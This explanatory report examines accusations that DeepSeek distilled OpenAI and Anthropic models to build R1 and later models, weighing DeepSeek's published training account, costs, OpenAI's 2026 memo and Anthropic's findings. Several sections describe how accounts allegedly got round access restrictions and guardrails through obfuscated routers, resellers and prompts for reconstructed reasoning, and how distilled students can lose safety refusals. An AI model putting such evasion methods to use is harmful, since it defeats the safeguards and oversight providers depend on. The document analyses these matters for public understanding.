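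V3 thus did the kind of grading that OpenAI said DeepSeek's employees had done with OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek-R1* does name an OpenAI model as a grader, but for testing. DeepSeek evaluated R1's open-ended answers on the benchmarks AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, following their standard procedure of having GPT-4 Turbo compare answers. It also compared R1 with GPT-4o and o1-mini.

DeepSeek's paper therefore supports a mild version of the claim that its staff used OpenAI's models. It also gives an innocent explanation for at least some of the grading requests OpenAI might have found in its records.

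### What DeepSeek told the referees

DeepSeek had not answered reporters' questions about distillation, but its researchers addressed the subject in exchanges with Nature's referees, released with the article. They said R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, Scientific American reported. They acknowledged that the base model would have taken in any AI-written text already on the web.

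Lewis Tunstall, a referee who works at the AI company Hugging Face, said he could not be completely sure that DeepSeek had not trained R1 on OpenAI's examples. But other labs' attempts to replicate the method suggested to him that it was probably good enough without those examples. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Kambhampati praised DeepSeek because it had "basically showed its hand", though he thought it was too early to draw conclusions about how its models work internally.

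These are judgments about whether the method is plausible. Referees can point out gaps and ask for more detail, as Nature's did about the kinds of data DeepSeek used. But DeepSeek did not publish the data with the article, and even a carefully written paper could leave out a source.

### The denial and OpenAI's letter

DeepSeek's denial is narrower than OpenAI's accusations. In its letter to the House committee, OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees got around its models' guardrails to extract "reasoning outputs", which "can be used" for distillation. DeepSeek said that R1 did not learn by copying such examples. Both statements could be true, because employees might have extracted o1's reasoning and studied it to see what good reasoning looks like, without putting it in a training set. For instance, knowing that o1 often checks its work could help a developer decide what to look for in a new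 model.

OpenAI also said that R1's reasoning contained structures and phrases like those of its own models. DeepSeek's account offers other explanations, including reinforcement learning and the style its annotators chose. OpenAI could help distinguish between these by comparing o1's hidden reasoning with that of R1 and R1-Zero, both of which DeepSeek released. If R1 used o1's characteristic phrases and R1-Zero did not, the phrases probably came from the starter examples or later training. If both used them, the starter examples would be a less likely source.

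The denial does not cover OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek employees used its models to grade answers and to filter and transform training data. *DeepSeek-R1* names V3 as the model used for most of this work, but not for all of the rewriting. Employees might also have developed a procedure on an OpenAI model before running it at scale on V3, for example by testing grading instructions on GPT-4. A description of the final training would not mention this earlier work.

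OpenAI's last claim was that DeepSeek had likely used leading open models to create synthetic data. DeepSeek's reported denial covers only OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says the base model's training data included no synthetic data, and the models it names at later stages are its own. But it doesn't name the model that did the rewriting, which could also have been another company's open model.

### Criticism of the paper

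Researchers with no stake in the dispute also criticized DeepSeek's limited description of its data. *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, a journal from Nature's publisher, carried a critical review of the Nature article. An AI governance researcher wrote the review and explained the objections in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*. DeepSeek had given the number of mathematics and programming problems it used, but had not said where the data came from, how it had collected them or whether there were copyright problems.

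This criticism is a little too sweeping, since DeepSeek does name some sources, including 5,151 problems from the programming site Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, a similar site. But the published numbers are hard to reconcile. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions in each, or 332,800 questions counting repeats. DeepSeek says this amounted to 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 different questions, but its list of reasoning questions for reinforcement learning adds up to fewer than 90,000. DeepSeek may have used a larger set for R1-Zero than the one it lists, but a reader can't tell where the other questions came from.

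A witness before the House China committee treated DeepSeek's R1 paper as an admission. Mahmood (2026), who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, wrote *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* for a hearing on 16 April. Citing the January 2026 version of the paper, Mahmood said that DeepSeek had described how it "used external data to improve the performance of R1", and presented this as support for the claim that DeepSeek had created R1 through a "distillation attack".

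Like every developer of a large language model, DeepSeek trained on text from outside the company, and it acknowledged that some of this text came from OpenAI's models. It did not admit to collecting answers from OpenAI's API to train R1, and it denied having trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI.

Mahmood cited the same paper for an estimate that DeepSeek's researchers had "likely used a few accounts to create a few thousand data samples". That is similar to the number of starter examples, but DeepSeek says those came from R1-Zero. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the testimony's claim that distillation had been substantial enough to make V3 call itself ChatGPT. A few thousand examples would be a tiny part of V3's training data, though they could affect its behaviour if DeepSeek used them late in training.

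### Reproducing the method

If other developers can produce strong reasoning with reinforcement learning, DeepSeek would not have needed o1's answers. Tunstall thought other laboratories' replications had made it "fairly clear" that reinforcement learning alone can produce very strong results, but Scientific American did not name the laboratories or report their scores. The replications are evidence that DeepSeek's method works, but they cannot show that DeepSeek used nothing else.

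DeepSeek's account may not rule out indirect help from OpenAI. Recent web pages probably include some AI-written solutions, so a base model trained on them may already reflect the influence of older chatbots before a laboratory applies reinforcement learning.

One DeepSeek experiment addresses part of this problem. It used Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model that Alibaba released in August 2024, before OpenAI released o1-preview. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own assistant version and 9.3% for GPT-4o. The model could not have learned this from o1's reasoning, although its training data might have included solutions by earlier AI models.

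A score of 22.3% is still far below R1's 79.8%. DeepSeek found that the size and quality of the base model mattered greatly. In its early work, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on the AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only with models of 32 billion parameters or more.

DeepSeek also compared reinforcement learning with distillation by training two copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, one by reinforcement learning and the other on the 800,000 examples from R1's development. The reinforcement learning copy solved 47.0% of the AIME problems, and the distilled copy solved 72.6%. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was cheaper and more effective for smaller models.

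This result gives some support to people who suspect DeepSeek, because it shows that copying from a strong reasoning model can work extremely well. A company with access to such a model's reasoning would have good reason to try it. But the student model in this experiment was trained on hundreds of thousands of solutions that showed every step. OpenAI hid o1's steps, and there is no public evidence that anyone at DeepSeek extracted them on that scale.

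### What each stage added

DeepSeek also published results from tests it ran after each stage of training. These results help show which of R1's abilities could have come from another model's text.

| Model after each stage | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (a separate model) | 77.9% | 1444 | 24.7% |
| V3-Base with starter examples | 59.0% | 1534 | 50.1% |
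| After more reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 1687 | 55.8% |
| After the 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 1746 | 62.1% |
| Finished R1 | 79.8% | 2029 | 87.6% |

R1-Zero was almost as good as the finished R1 at mathematics. It scored higher than R1 on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (88.1% to 78.8%) and on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond (75.8% to 71.5%). If DeepSeek trained R1-Zero as it says, copied solutions were not necessary for R1's mathematical ability, beyond any the base model had learned from the web. Anyone can download R1-Zero and check its scores, but that would not confirm how DeepSeek trained it.

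R1 is also unlikely to have got its scores by memorising test questions. The 2025 AIME problems came out after DeepSeek had trained R1, and it solved 75% of them, compared with 80% for o1 and 22% for V3. This doesn't rule out copying, because a distilled model can also solve new problems.

Outside help could have contributed more to programming and open-ended writing, where R1 was much better than R1-Zero. R1's Codeforces rating rose most in the final round of reinforcement learning, when programs were still checking the code. Its score on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answer to a reference answer, was more than three times R1-Zero's. Examples of good answers and grades from a capable model are particularly useful for open-ended writing. If DeepSeek used OpenAI's models in training, they probably did more for R1's manner and general helpfulness than for its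 mathematics.

### What the training cost

The low cost of R1 was the other thing that distillation was supposed to explain. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the time its chips were running by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for each chip. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and *DeepSeek-R1* give these figures for Nvidia's H800 chip:

| Training | Chip hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
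| V3: learning from general text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: learning to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: training as an assistant | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The R1 figures are consistent with DeepSeek's description of the work. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,376 chip hours. R1's added cost of $294,000 is about 5% of what V3 cost, so quoting it as the cost of building R1 leaves out nearly all the computing.

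DeepSeek must have spent much more than even the total of $5.87 million, which covers only the computing for successful runs, at an assumed rental price. It excludes salaries, the annotators who wrote and checked examples, data collection and failed experiments. DeepSeek mentions trying several smaller models first, and also a method that graded each step of the reasoning, which it did not find successful. The total is therefore not comparable with American companies' entire research spending. Scientific American compared it with the tens of millions of dollars that rival models are thought to have cost, and it is still low by that standard.

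Distillation is not needed to explain how much computing V3's training took. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to estimate that training a model of V3's design should take about 2.5 million chip hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. V3 takes much less computing to train than an ordinary model of the same total size because it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

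This check relies on DeepSeek's own description of V3, so it shows only that the reported cost fits the reported design. It doesn't predict how good the model should be, and DeepSeek could have used OpenAI's answers to get better results from the same amount of computing. But the check counts against the claim, made to Congress in May 2025, that training on ChatGPT's answers brought R1's cost down to about $6 million. More than 90% of the reported cost was for training V3 on general text, and DeepSeek paid for that whether or not it later used OpenAI's models.

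Distillation might not have saved much money on the reasoning stage either. The 800,000 examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens. At $60 per million output tokens, buying that much text would cost about $259,000, nearly as much as DeepSeek's total reported cost for R1-Zero and R1. Copying would have been more valuable for saving time, because a developer with good examples can avoid months of unsuccessful experiments. DeepSeek's cost figures leave out those experiments, so they can't show whether it saved time this way.

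### How much distillation could explain

People who follow the dispute closely still disagree about how much distillation matters. Toner told the Senate in April 2026 that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models, and that they probably benefited. But she thought it "unlikely that distillation is the sole—or even primary—factor" in their ability to keep up. She cited the skill of Chinese scientists and engineers, and other ways of obtaining American technology, such as hacking and recruiting insiders. She was speaking about Chinese developers in general, and said public information did not show how large a part distillation played.

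Mahmood told the House committee that Chinese AI development was "largely founded on" distillation. The main argument was that the best Chinese models had consistently been about seven months behind the best American ones since 2023. Mahmood thought that independent innovation was very unlikely to produce such a steady gap, but that copying naturally would, because a company can't distil a model before it comes out.

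A steady gap is weak evidence for this. Chinese developers also read American research, learn what is possible from each new product, and have had restricted access to the best chips. Any of these could keep them a few months behind without distillation. Mahmood conceded in the same testimony that it was "hard to estimate" how much distillation was speeding up Chinese AI, which is difficult to reconcile with calling it the foundation.

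For R1, the evidence fits Toner's view better. DeepSeek learned from o1's release that a reasoning model was possible, which was valuable even without any of o1's answers. Text from OpenAI's models on the web may have made V3 a better starting point, and DeepSeek could have used OpenAI's models for rewriting, grading or examples of good writing. But R1-Zero is hard to explain if distillation was decisive. It came close to o1 in mathematics, and unless DeepSeek's description of it is false, most of that ability came from reinforcement learning on a capable base model.

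## OpenAI's February 2026 memo to the House China committee

OpenAI wrote to the House China committee again on 12 February 2026, ten months after the committee published four sentences of OpenAI's earlier letter. In the new memo, titled "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI", OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of OpenAI and other American laboratories. Reuters and Bloomberg reported on the memo the same day, and a copy later became public.

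In the memo, OpenAI concentrated on how DeepSeek employees had gained access to its models, whereas the published part of the 2025 letter was mostly about what the employees had obtained from those models and how R1 resembled them.

### Two sentences about DeepSeek employees

Most of the evidence about DeepSeek itself is in two sentences that Seetharaman and Arámburo quoted in full for Reuters. In the first, OpenAI said it had observed "accounts associated with DeepSeek employees developing methods to circumvent OpenAI's access restrictions". It said the accounts reached models through "obfuscated third-party routers" and in other ways that hid where the requests came from.

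A third-party router is a service that passes its customers' requests on to many companies' models. Many ordinary businesses use one to compare models or switch between them without opening an account with every developer. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees used routers to hide that requests came from them.

OpenAI did not say how it had linked the accounts to the employees. Bloomberg described the finding more tentatively than Reuters did, writing that an internal review "suggests" the accounts tried to get around "existing guardrails". Deccan Chronicle also ran Bloomberg's report, under the title *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*.

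Calling the memo's access restrictions "guardrails" could confuse them with the guardrails in the 2025 letter, which were probably the training and filters that stop a model from revealing its hidden reasoning. The access restrictions control who may use the model. Someone in Hangzhou who gets past them has the same access as a customer in Ohio, who can't see the hidden reasoning either.

In the second sentence, OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had "developed code to access U.S. AI models and obtain outputs for distillation". It introduced this claim with "We also know", the most confident language it had publicly used about DeepSeek.

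OpenAI now said that DeepSeek employees had collected outputs "for distillation", whereas in its 2025 letter it had said only that reasoning outputs "can be used" that way. The stated purpose matters because writing code to send requests to a model is a normal use of an API. If OpenAI was right, the employees were not just comparing models or getting help with their programming. OpenAI still did not say that DeepSeek had trained a model on the outputs they collected.

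It is not obvious how OpenAI could know this. The code would have run on DeepSeek's computers, so OpenAI would have seen the requests but not the program that sent them. The phrase "U.S. AI models" also seems to include other companies' models, and OpenAI cannot see requests to those.

OpenAI may know about the code because DeepSeek employees asked ChatGPT to help write or fix it. OpenAI would then have the code in its records, perhaps with comments explaining what it was for. This would also fit the odd phrase about accounts "developing methods", because an account that only sent requests through a router would not normally reveal the arrangement's design. Another company or an informant could have told OpenAI instead. If OpenAI has the code, it is much better evidence of purpose than a large number of requests.

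### Claims about Chinese developers in general

OpenAI also made accusations that were not specifically about DeepSeek. It said it had seen behaviour consistent with distillation from "several major Chinese LLM providers" and some university laboratories, according to Mahmood. It also described networks of unauthorised resellers, which buy access to its models and resell it to people OpenAI would not accept as customers. It said most of the distillation it had seen was tied to China, and occasionally some to Russia.

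The university laboratories are a less clear case than the companies, because AI researchers largely accept distillation for academic research. A Chinese laboratory would still break OpenAI's rule against use from China, but it might not intend to compete.

OpenAI also said that Chinese developers had moved beyond extracting chains of thought to "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" that combined synthetic data, large-scale cleaning and preference training. For example, a developer who wants a model that writes good letters could have a stronger model write thousands of letters, remove duplicates and correct mistakes. The developer would then train a student model on the cleaned letters. Finally, the student would write two versions of each new letter, and the stronger model would choose the better one.

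In a common form of preference training, the developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score $r$. The difference between two scores determines how likely the reward model thinks it is that the judge will prefer answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If letter A scores 1.0 and letter B scores 0.5, the predicted probability that the stronger model chooses A is 0.62. If it chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.62, or 0.47. Training might widen the difference between the scores to 2, which raises the probability to 0.88 and lowers the loss to 0.13. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the student to give answers with high scores.

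This method needs very little text from the stronger model. DeepSeek says it had V3 compare pairs of answers four times each and kept 66,000 pairs to train R1's helpfulness reward model. That is at least 264,000 comparisons. If an outside model had made them and answered each with a single letter, its output would have been about as long as a short novel. By comparison, the 800,000 examples from R1's development contain about 4.3 billion tokens. A company that watches for customers taking huge amounts of text could miss this kind of use, and hiding a model's reasoning does little to prevent it.

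Mahmood told Congress that distillers "no longer just steal training data" but also use OpenAI's models to filter data and simulate human feedback. In the 2025 letter, OpenAI had already accused DeepSeek employees of using its models to grade answers and to filter and transform data. The newer claim was that several Chinese developers had combined these uses into one process.

Some readers also applied OpenAI's general accusations to DeepSeek. Mahmood counted it among the companies using multi-stage pipelines. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, wrote in *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) that DeepSeek had relied on unauthorised resellers. DeepSeek may have done both, but OpenAI had made these claims about Chinese companies more broadly.

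### R1 or later models

News reports differed on whether the memo concerned R1 or DeepSeek's later models. Bloomberg wrote that DeepSeek was extracting results to train "the next generation" of R1. The first version of the Reuters report by Seetharaman and Arámburo said DeepSeek had "targeted" American laboratories to train its own models, and its headline said DeepSeek "trained its AI" this way. A reader could easily have taken the past tense to mean R1. A later version said DeepSeek "is targeting" the laboratories.

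FDD read the memo as describing copying that had continued over the past year. FDD also wrote that OpenAI and Microsoft had both claimed in early 2025 that R1 was partly trained on ChatGPT, but neither company had said that much on the record.

Bloomberg's reading fits the wording best. OpenAI described the effort as "ongoing" and said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of avoiding its defences. Any method that DeepSeek employees adopted after January 2025 could not have helped make R1. The sentence about code is harder to place in time because OpenAI gave no date.

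| Claim in the memo | About whom | New since the published part of the 2025 letter? | R1 or later models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts developed ways round access restrictions, including routers | DeepSeek employees | Yes, though the House committee had already alleged aliases and hidden payments | Probably later models |
| Employees wrote code to collect outputs for distillation | DeepSeek employees | Yes | Either |
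| Resellers helped users evade OpenAI's controls | Chinese companies in general | Yes | Not tied to a model |
| Developers moved to multi-stage pipelines | Chinese developers in general | Partly, since the letter described grading and filtering by DeepSeek | Mostly later models |

The memo therefore adds little to the case that DeepSeek made R1 from OpenAI's outputs. It could make the earlier accusation somewhat more believable, since a company that hid how it collected training data in 2025 may well have done the same in 2024. But DeepSeek's staff had more reason to try distillation after R1, because their own experiments had shown how well it worked on smaller models.

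### Missing details

OpenAI did not say how many accounts it had connected to DeepSeek, how many requests those accounts had sent, when they had sent them, or which models they had used. It published no logs or code samples, and did not connect any of the collected outputs to a particular training run.

OpenAI had good reason to keep some of this secret, because if it explained how it had recognised the accounts, their operators would know what to change. But a total number of requests or a range of dates would reveal much less. Eleven days later, Anthropic, a rival American AI company, published counts of accounts and exchanges in its own accusation against DeepSeek, so a company could be more specific without revealing everything.

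These omissions make it hard to judge how serious the conduct was. Most of what OpenAI wrote about access would fit either five employees sending 2,000 requests each through a router to see how OpenAI's newest model answered, or an organised effort to collect 50 million answers. The words "for distillation" make the first less likely, but they could describe a small experiment or a major source of training data.

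### Restrictions, identity checks and bans

By February 2026 OpenAI had several defences against distillation. It did not offer its models in China, and it had been blocking API traffic from unsupported countries since July 2024. In April 2025 it began requiring organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued ID before using some of its most advanced models through the API. It also continued to hide its reasoning models' raw chains of thought.

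OpenAI also used classifiers, programs that check how customers use a model for signs of distillation. Reuters reported that OpenAI removed users who appeared to be distilling its models to build a rival. OpenAI told the committee that distillation had nevertheless continued and become more sophisticated.

Classifiers are difficult to use because so few customers are distilling. As a hypothetical example, if OpenAI had a million API accounts, 100 of them belonging to distillers, a classifier that caught 95% of the distillers and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 95 distillers and about 10,000 innocent accounts. Fewer than one in 100 flagged accounts would belong to a distiller. Flagging only the most suspicious accounts would reduce false alarms but miss more distillers. Toner similarly told senators that many ways of clamping down on distillation would probably also flag legitimate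 customers.

### Why the defences make attribution harder

Someone whom OpenAI blocks may come back through an intermediary, which makes it much harder to link an account or a stream of requests to a particular person or company. A DeepSeek employee who opens an account from Hangzhou with a work email address is easy to trace. If that employee goes through a router instead, OpenAI may see only the router's account and internet address.

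A router also mixes each customer's requests with many others. Suppose it passes 10 million requests a day to OpenAI, and 100,000 of them come from one AI laboratory. That is only 1% of the router's traffic, but in eight days the laboratory would collect 800,000 answers, as many as the examples DeepSeek used to train its small reasoning models. OpenAI can still read the requests, and it may notice thousands with the same unusual instructions. It might correctly conclude that somebody is distilling its model but not know who.

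A router that keeps good records could tell OpenAI which customer sent the requests, but an unauthorised reseller has little reason to help, since its business depends on getting round OpenAI's rules. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Chinese laboratories use commercial services of this kind because Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China. Such services can also attract ordinary users who want an American chatbot for work or study, and their traffic makes the laboratories' requests harder to spot.

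Identity checks have a similar weakness. They work well against people who cannot produce an acceptable document, but a reseller can pass the check once and then serve customers who were never checked. OpenAI would have only the reseller's name on file. Bans can also make an operator harder to track. OpenAI can connect an account's new requests to its old ones, but it may lose that connection if it closes the account and the operator returns through someone else's.

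Hiding the reasoning also makes attribution harder, because a student model trained only on final answers or grades is less likely to pick up phrases that investigators could trace to the teacher. OpenAI had good reason to adopt each of these defences, but as they stop more careless users, a larger share of the remaining distillation will come from people who are hard to identify.

None of this explains how OpenAI connected the accounts to DeepSeek employees if routers were hiding their source. OpenAI may have known the accounts from before they began using routers, or the users may have made a mistake. Either would be a sound basis for attribution, but OpenAI did not say which it had.

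A developer may not need to send requests to a model if it can buy other people's saved conversations. Martindale (2026) wrote in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that direct collection might be simple enough to stop, but that these purchases were harder to prevent. The original users may have been asking for help with their homework or taxes, so a classifier would find nothing suspicious. The buyer would also never have agreed to OpenAI's terms. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report finding that American firms were helping to supply the data used to train Chinese models.

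### DeepSeek's expected release

OpenAI told the committee that it was sending an update before DeepSeek's expected release of a "new, more powerful model" at Lunar New Year, according to TelecomLive's *Sam Altman’s OpenAI accuses Chinese DeepSeek of copying AI models*. The holiday fell on 17 February, five days after OpenAI sent the memo. DeepSeek had released R1 shortly before the same holiday a year earlier, causing great alarm in Washington.

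The timing let OpenAI offer an explanation for the new model's quality before anyone had seen it. If the model turned out to be very good, members of Congress would already have heard that DeepSeek was copying. This may have been part of the purpose, though a company that expects a competitor to release a model based on its own work also has an honest reason to warn people in advance.

Bloomberg noted that DeepSeek had released only minor upgrades since R1, while its competitors released many new models. DeepSeek had hoped to release a model for agents, which carry out tasks on their own, in late 2025. This slow year slightly weakens the case that distillation was the main reason for DeepSeek's success. If its employees kept collecting outputs from American models throughout 2025, those outputs were not enough to produce another model as successful as R1, though the employees may have been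 saving them for the next model.

### Safety and censorship

OpenAI also argued that distillation was dangerous because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was particularly worried about misuse in biology and chemistry. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), published the same month by an industry body to which OpenAI belongs, also warned that distillation could let malicious actors reproduce a model's main abilities "without necessarily replicating the accompanying safety measures".

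This can happen because a student learns only from the examples its developer chooses. Suppose a developer collects a million of the teacher's answers about chemistry, mathematics and programming, and throws away every refusal. The student may become much better at chemistry without learning when to refuse. The teacher's refusals limit what the developer can collect, but the student could still use its general skill in chemistry to help someone with a dangerous request.

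The safety argument does not depend on whether DeepSeek copied anything, however. A company that trained an equally capable model on its own could also give it weak safeguards. DeepSeek releases its weights, so other people can retrain its models to remove their safeguards. The risk comes from the model's abilities and how the company releases it, and distillation matters mainly if it helps the company reach those abilities sooner. OpenAI also wrote that Chinese models were "actively cutting corners" on safe training and deployment, which would be a problem with or without distillation.

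OpenAI also complained that DeepSeek's chatbot censored answers about Taiwan and the Tiananmen Square massacre. This may reasonably matter to governments and businesses choosing a model, but it is not evidence of copying. A model that only imitated ChatGPT would have discussed both subjects, so DeepSeek must have used other training or filters to censor them.

FDD and Bloomberg described the memo's safety section differently. FDD wrote that OpenAI had described potential efforts to override ChatGPT's own protections on chemical and biological weapons. Bloomberg described a concern about safeguards disappearing when developers copy a model, which is a much less serious accusation against DeepSeek's employees.

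### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI's request on distillation was fairly modest. Mahmood reported that it wanted the government to work with companies "to establish norms and best practices on distillation defenses". OpenAI had reason not to ask for a general ban, since it distils its own models and sells distillation tools. The Frontier Model Forum also defended authorised distillation, such as adapting a model for the life sciences.

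In a passage of the memo quoted by TelecomLive, OpenAI also wrote that "infrastructure is destiny" and that chips, power and data centres would determine which countries could train and run the best models. Washington was already arguing about Chinese access to chips. Trump had moved at the end of 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 processors to China, and critics feared that the chips would speed up DeepSeek's progress.

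Congress and the White House soon went beyond shared norms. In April 2026 the White House science office released a policy memorandum on curbing distillation, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed several export control bills, including the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. In *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration’s Actions to Stop China’s AI Theft*, the House Select Committee on China welcomed the administration's action and promised more legislation to restrict China's use of distillation to gain access to technology. The committee's *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, published on 16 April 2026, listed the extraction of American models' abilities through "industrial-scale fraud" alongside chip smuggling.

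OpenAI's memo was only one cause of this, because other companies had made similar accusations by then. Toner recommended a narrower response, in which the government would share information about threats and help companies watch for misuse in general. She warned that concentrating on distillation could distract from hacking and insiders. In November the House Homeland Security Committee was still recommending that the government share threat information and penalise illicit extraction.

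### Moolenaar, DeepSeek and the Chinese response

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House China committee, responded on the day OpenAI sent the memo. "This is part of the CCP's playbook: steal, copy, and kill", he said, referring to the Chinese Communist Party. He expected Chinese companies to keep exploiting American models "just like when they ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek".

Moolenaar treated the old accusation about R1 as settled, although his committee had called it only "highly likely" in the body of its 2025 report. He also blamed the Chinese Communist Party, whereas OpenAI's two sentences about access and code referred to DeepSeek employees.

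Moolenaar's committee had also recently obtained records that, according to Bloomberg, indicated Nvidia had given DeepSeek technical support to improve and co-design R1. This support, rather than copying from OpenAI, might explain some of DeepSeek's efficiency.

DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters. Neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese embassy in Washington immediately responded to Bloomberg, and OpenAI declined to comment on the memo. DeepSeek had earlier told Nature's referees that R1 did not learn by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but it had said nothing about what its employees were doing in 2025, so its denial doesn't answer the new claims.

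In May, a research centre at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai made a more developed Chinese objection. In an introduction to the dispute, it complained that American laboratories were presenting a "widely accepted industry technique" as intellectual property theft and even a threat to national security. This is a fair criticism of people who treat all distillation as theft. But OpenAI was objecting to the use of its models without permission and to the concealment, and the data for an ordinary technique can still be obtained improperly.

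American definitions give the Chinese objection some support. CNAS defines adversarial distillation as extracting abilities through unauthorised access to build models for a foreign adversary or entities under its jurisdiction. A French company that did what OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of doing would break OpenAI's terms, but its conduct would not meet this definition. OpenAI's own use of the term depends on permission and competition, so it would cover both companies.

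### OpenAI's commercial interest

The most common reason for distrusting OpenAI's account is that the company stood to gain from being believed. DeepSeek gives its models away, while OpenAI has spent billions of dollars on infrastructure and charges for its best services. Bloomberg pointed out that free models built by distillation could threaten that business. A year before the memo, OpenAI had asked the White House for a policy that might require allied countries to ban Chinese models that created security risks.

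The accusation also protected OpenAI's argument that chips and data centres decide who can build the best AI. R1 was a problem for that argument because DeepSeek had apparently come close to OpenAI with much less infrastructure, but it was less of a problem if DeepSeek had copied OpenAI's models. 404 Media had made a similar criticism in January 2025, when it described the accusation as a "narrative" that OpenAI and its allies were promoting to explain how DeepSeek had done so well for so little money.

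OpenAI's commercial interest is a reason to ask it for evidence, but it doesn't show that the accusation is false. Victims of a breach of contract nearly always have something to gain by complaining. Only OpenAI, the users and any intermediaries they went through can see who used its models, so ignoring interested witnesses would leave almost no evidence about what happened.

OpenAI is unlikely to have invented the activity, because knowingly making a false statement to a congressional investigation can be a crime. The memo was also embarrassing, since it showed that customers OpenAI had tried to exclude were still getting in. These reasons count less against exaggeration. OpenAI could have written every sentence truthfully and still have left out that the accounts were few or the collection small.

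Just Security offered another answer to the objection, writing that OpenAI's disclosure "corroborates the pattern" Anthropic had reported. Separate records from two companies are better evidence than records from one, though both companies had an interest in discrediting a cheap competitor. Anthropic's records also concern the use of Claude, so they can make OpenAI's account of DeepSeek's behaviour more plausible, but they don't show that anyone at DeepSeek collected answers from OpenAI.

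Toner told the Senate there was "strong evidence" that Chinese companies were distilling American models, but the evidence she cited was the American companies' own reports, including OpenAI's memo. She may seem a more independent judge because she was one of the board members who removed Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, days before he returned. Her testimony shows that an informed outsider found the reports credible, but not that anyone had checked them.

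OpenAI could largely answer the objection without publishing anything that would help distillers. It could let an independent auditor inspect the account records under a confidentiality agreement and report how many accounts there were, how firmly the evidence tied them to DeepSeek and how much they had collected. Toner recommended this kind of arrangement for other sensitive information that AI companies hold. An audit could not show what DeepSeek did with the answers, but it would give the public a reason other than trust in OpenAI to believe the claims about access.

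## What other companies and US agencies reported about DeepSeek

No outsider had checked the records behind OpenAI's memo, but other American companies could offer separate evidence, because a laboratory that wanted training data from OpenAI's models would probably want it from rival models too. Google and Anthropic both published accounts of distillation in February 2026, but only Anthropic named DeepSeek. In September, three US security agencies went further than either company, saying that DeepSeek had used American models to train R1.

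### What DeepSeek asked Claude to do

On 23 February Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributed 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000, or about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek. It did not say how many of the accounts were DeepSeek's.

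Some of the requests asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed response and write it out step by step. For example, if given "7 × 8 = 56", Claude might reply that 7 × 7 is 49 and that adding another 7 gives 56. A student model trained on this reply would learn the steps as well as the result.

This method produces a chain of thought without revealing the hidden one. Claude already has the answer when it writes the explanation, so it may leave out the false starts and corrections that a reasoning model learns from. But the explanation can still be good training data, and a company can't easily stop customers from asking for one. OpenAI may have meant something similar by "reasoning outputs" in its 2025 letter, though it said DeepSeek employees had got around guardrails to obtain them.

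Other requests were for Claude to grade answers against a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. Anthropic said this made Claude function as a reward model for reinforcement learning. OpenAI had similarly alleged in 2025 that DeepSeek employees used its models to grade responses. Some of the grading could have been ordinary testing, and Anthropic published no examples that would help a reader tell.

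The third group of requests is harder to explain as testing. DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about subjects such as dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thought DeepSeek was probably using these to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects.

### How Anthropic traced the accounts

Anthropic said the DeepSeek accounts sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods. It thought they were "load balancing", or spreading work across several accounts so that none reaches its limit and the work continues if one fails. If Anthropic attributed the accounts correctly, DeepSeek's staff must have used a program to send the requests, because people typing questions by hand would not produce this pattern. In its memo, OpenAI had also described DeepSeek employees writing code to collect outputs.

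Anthropic said it traced the accounts to "specific researchers" at DeepSeek using request metadata, the information that accompanies a request apart from its text. This is a much firmer identification than the one Bloomberg's sources described in January 2025, which was that Microsoft's researchers believed a group "may be linked" to DeepSeek.

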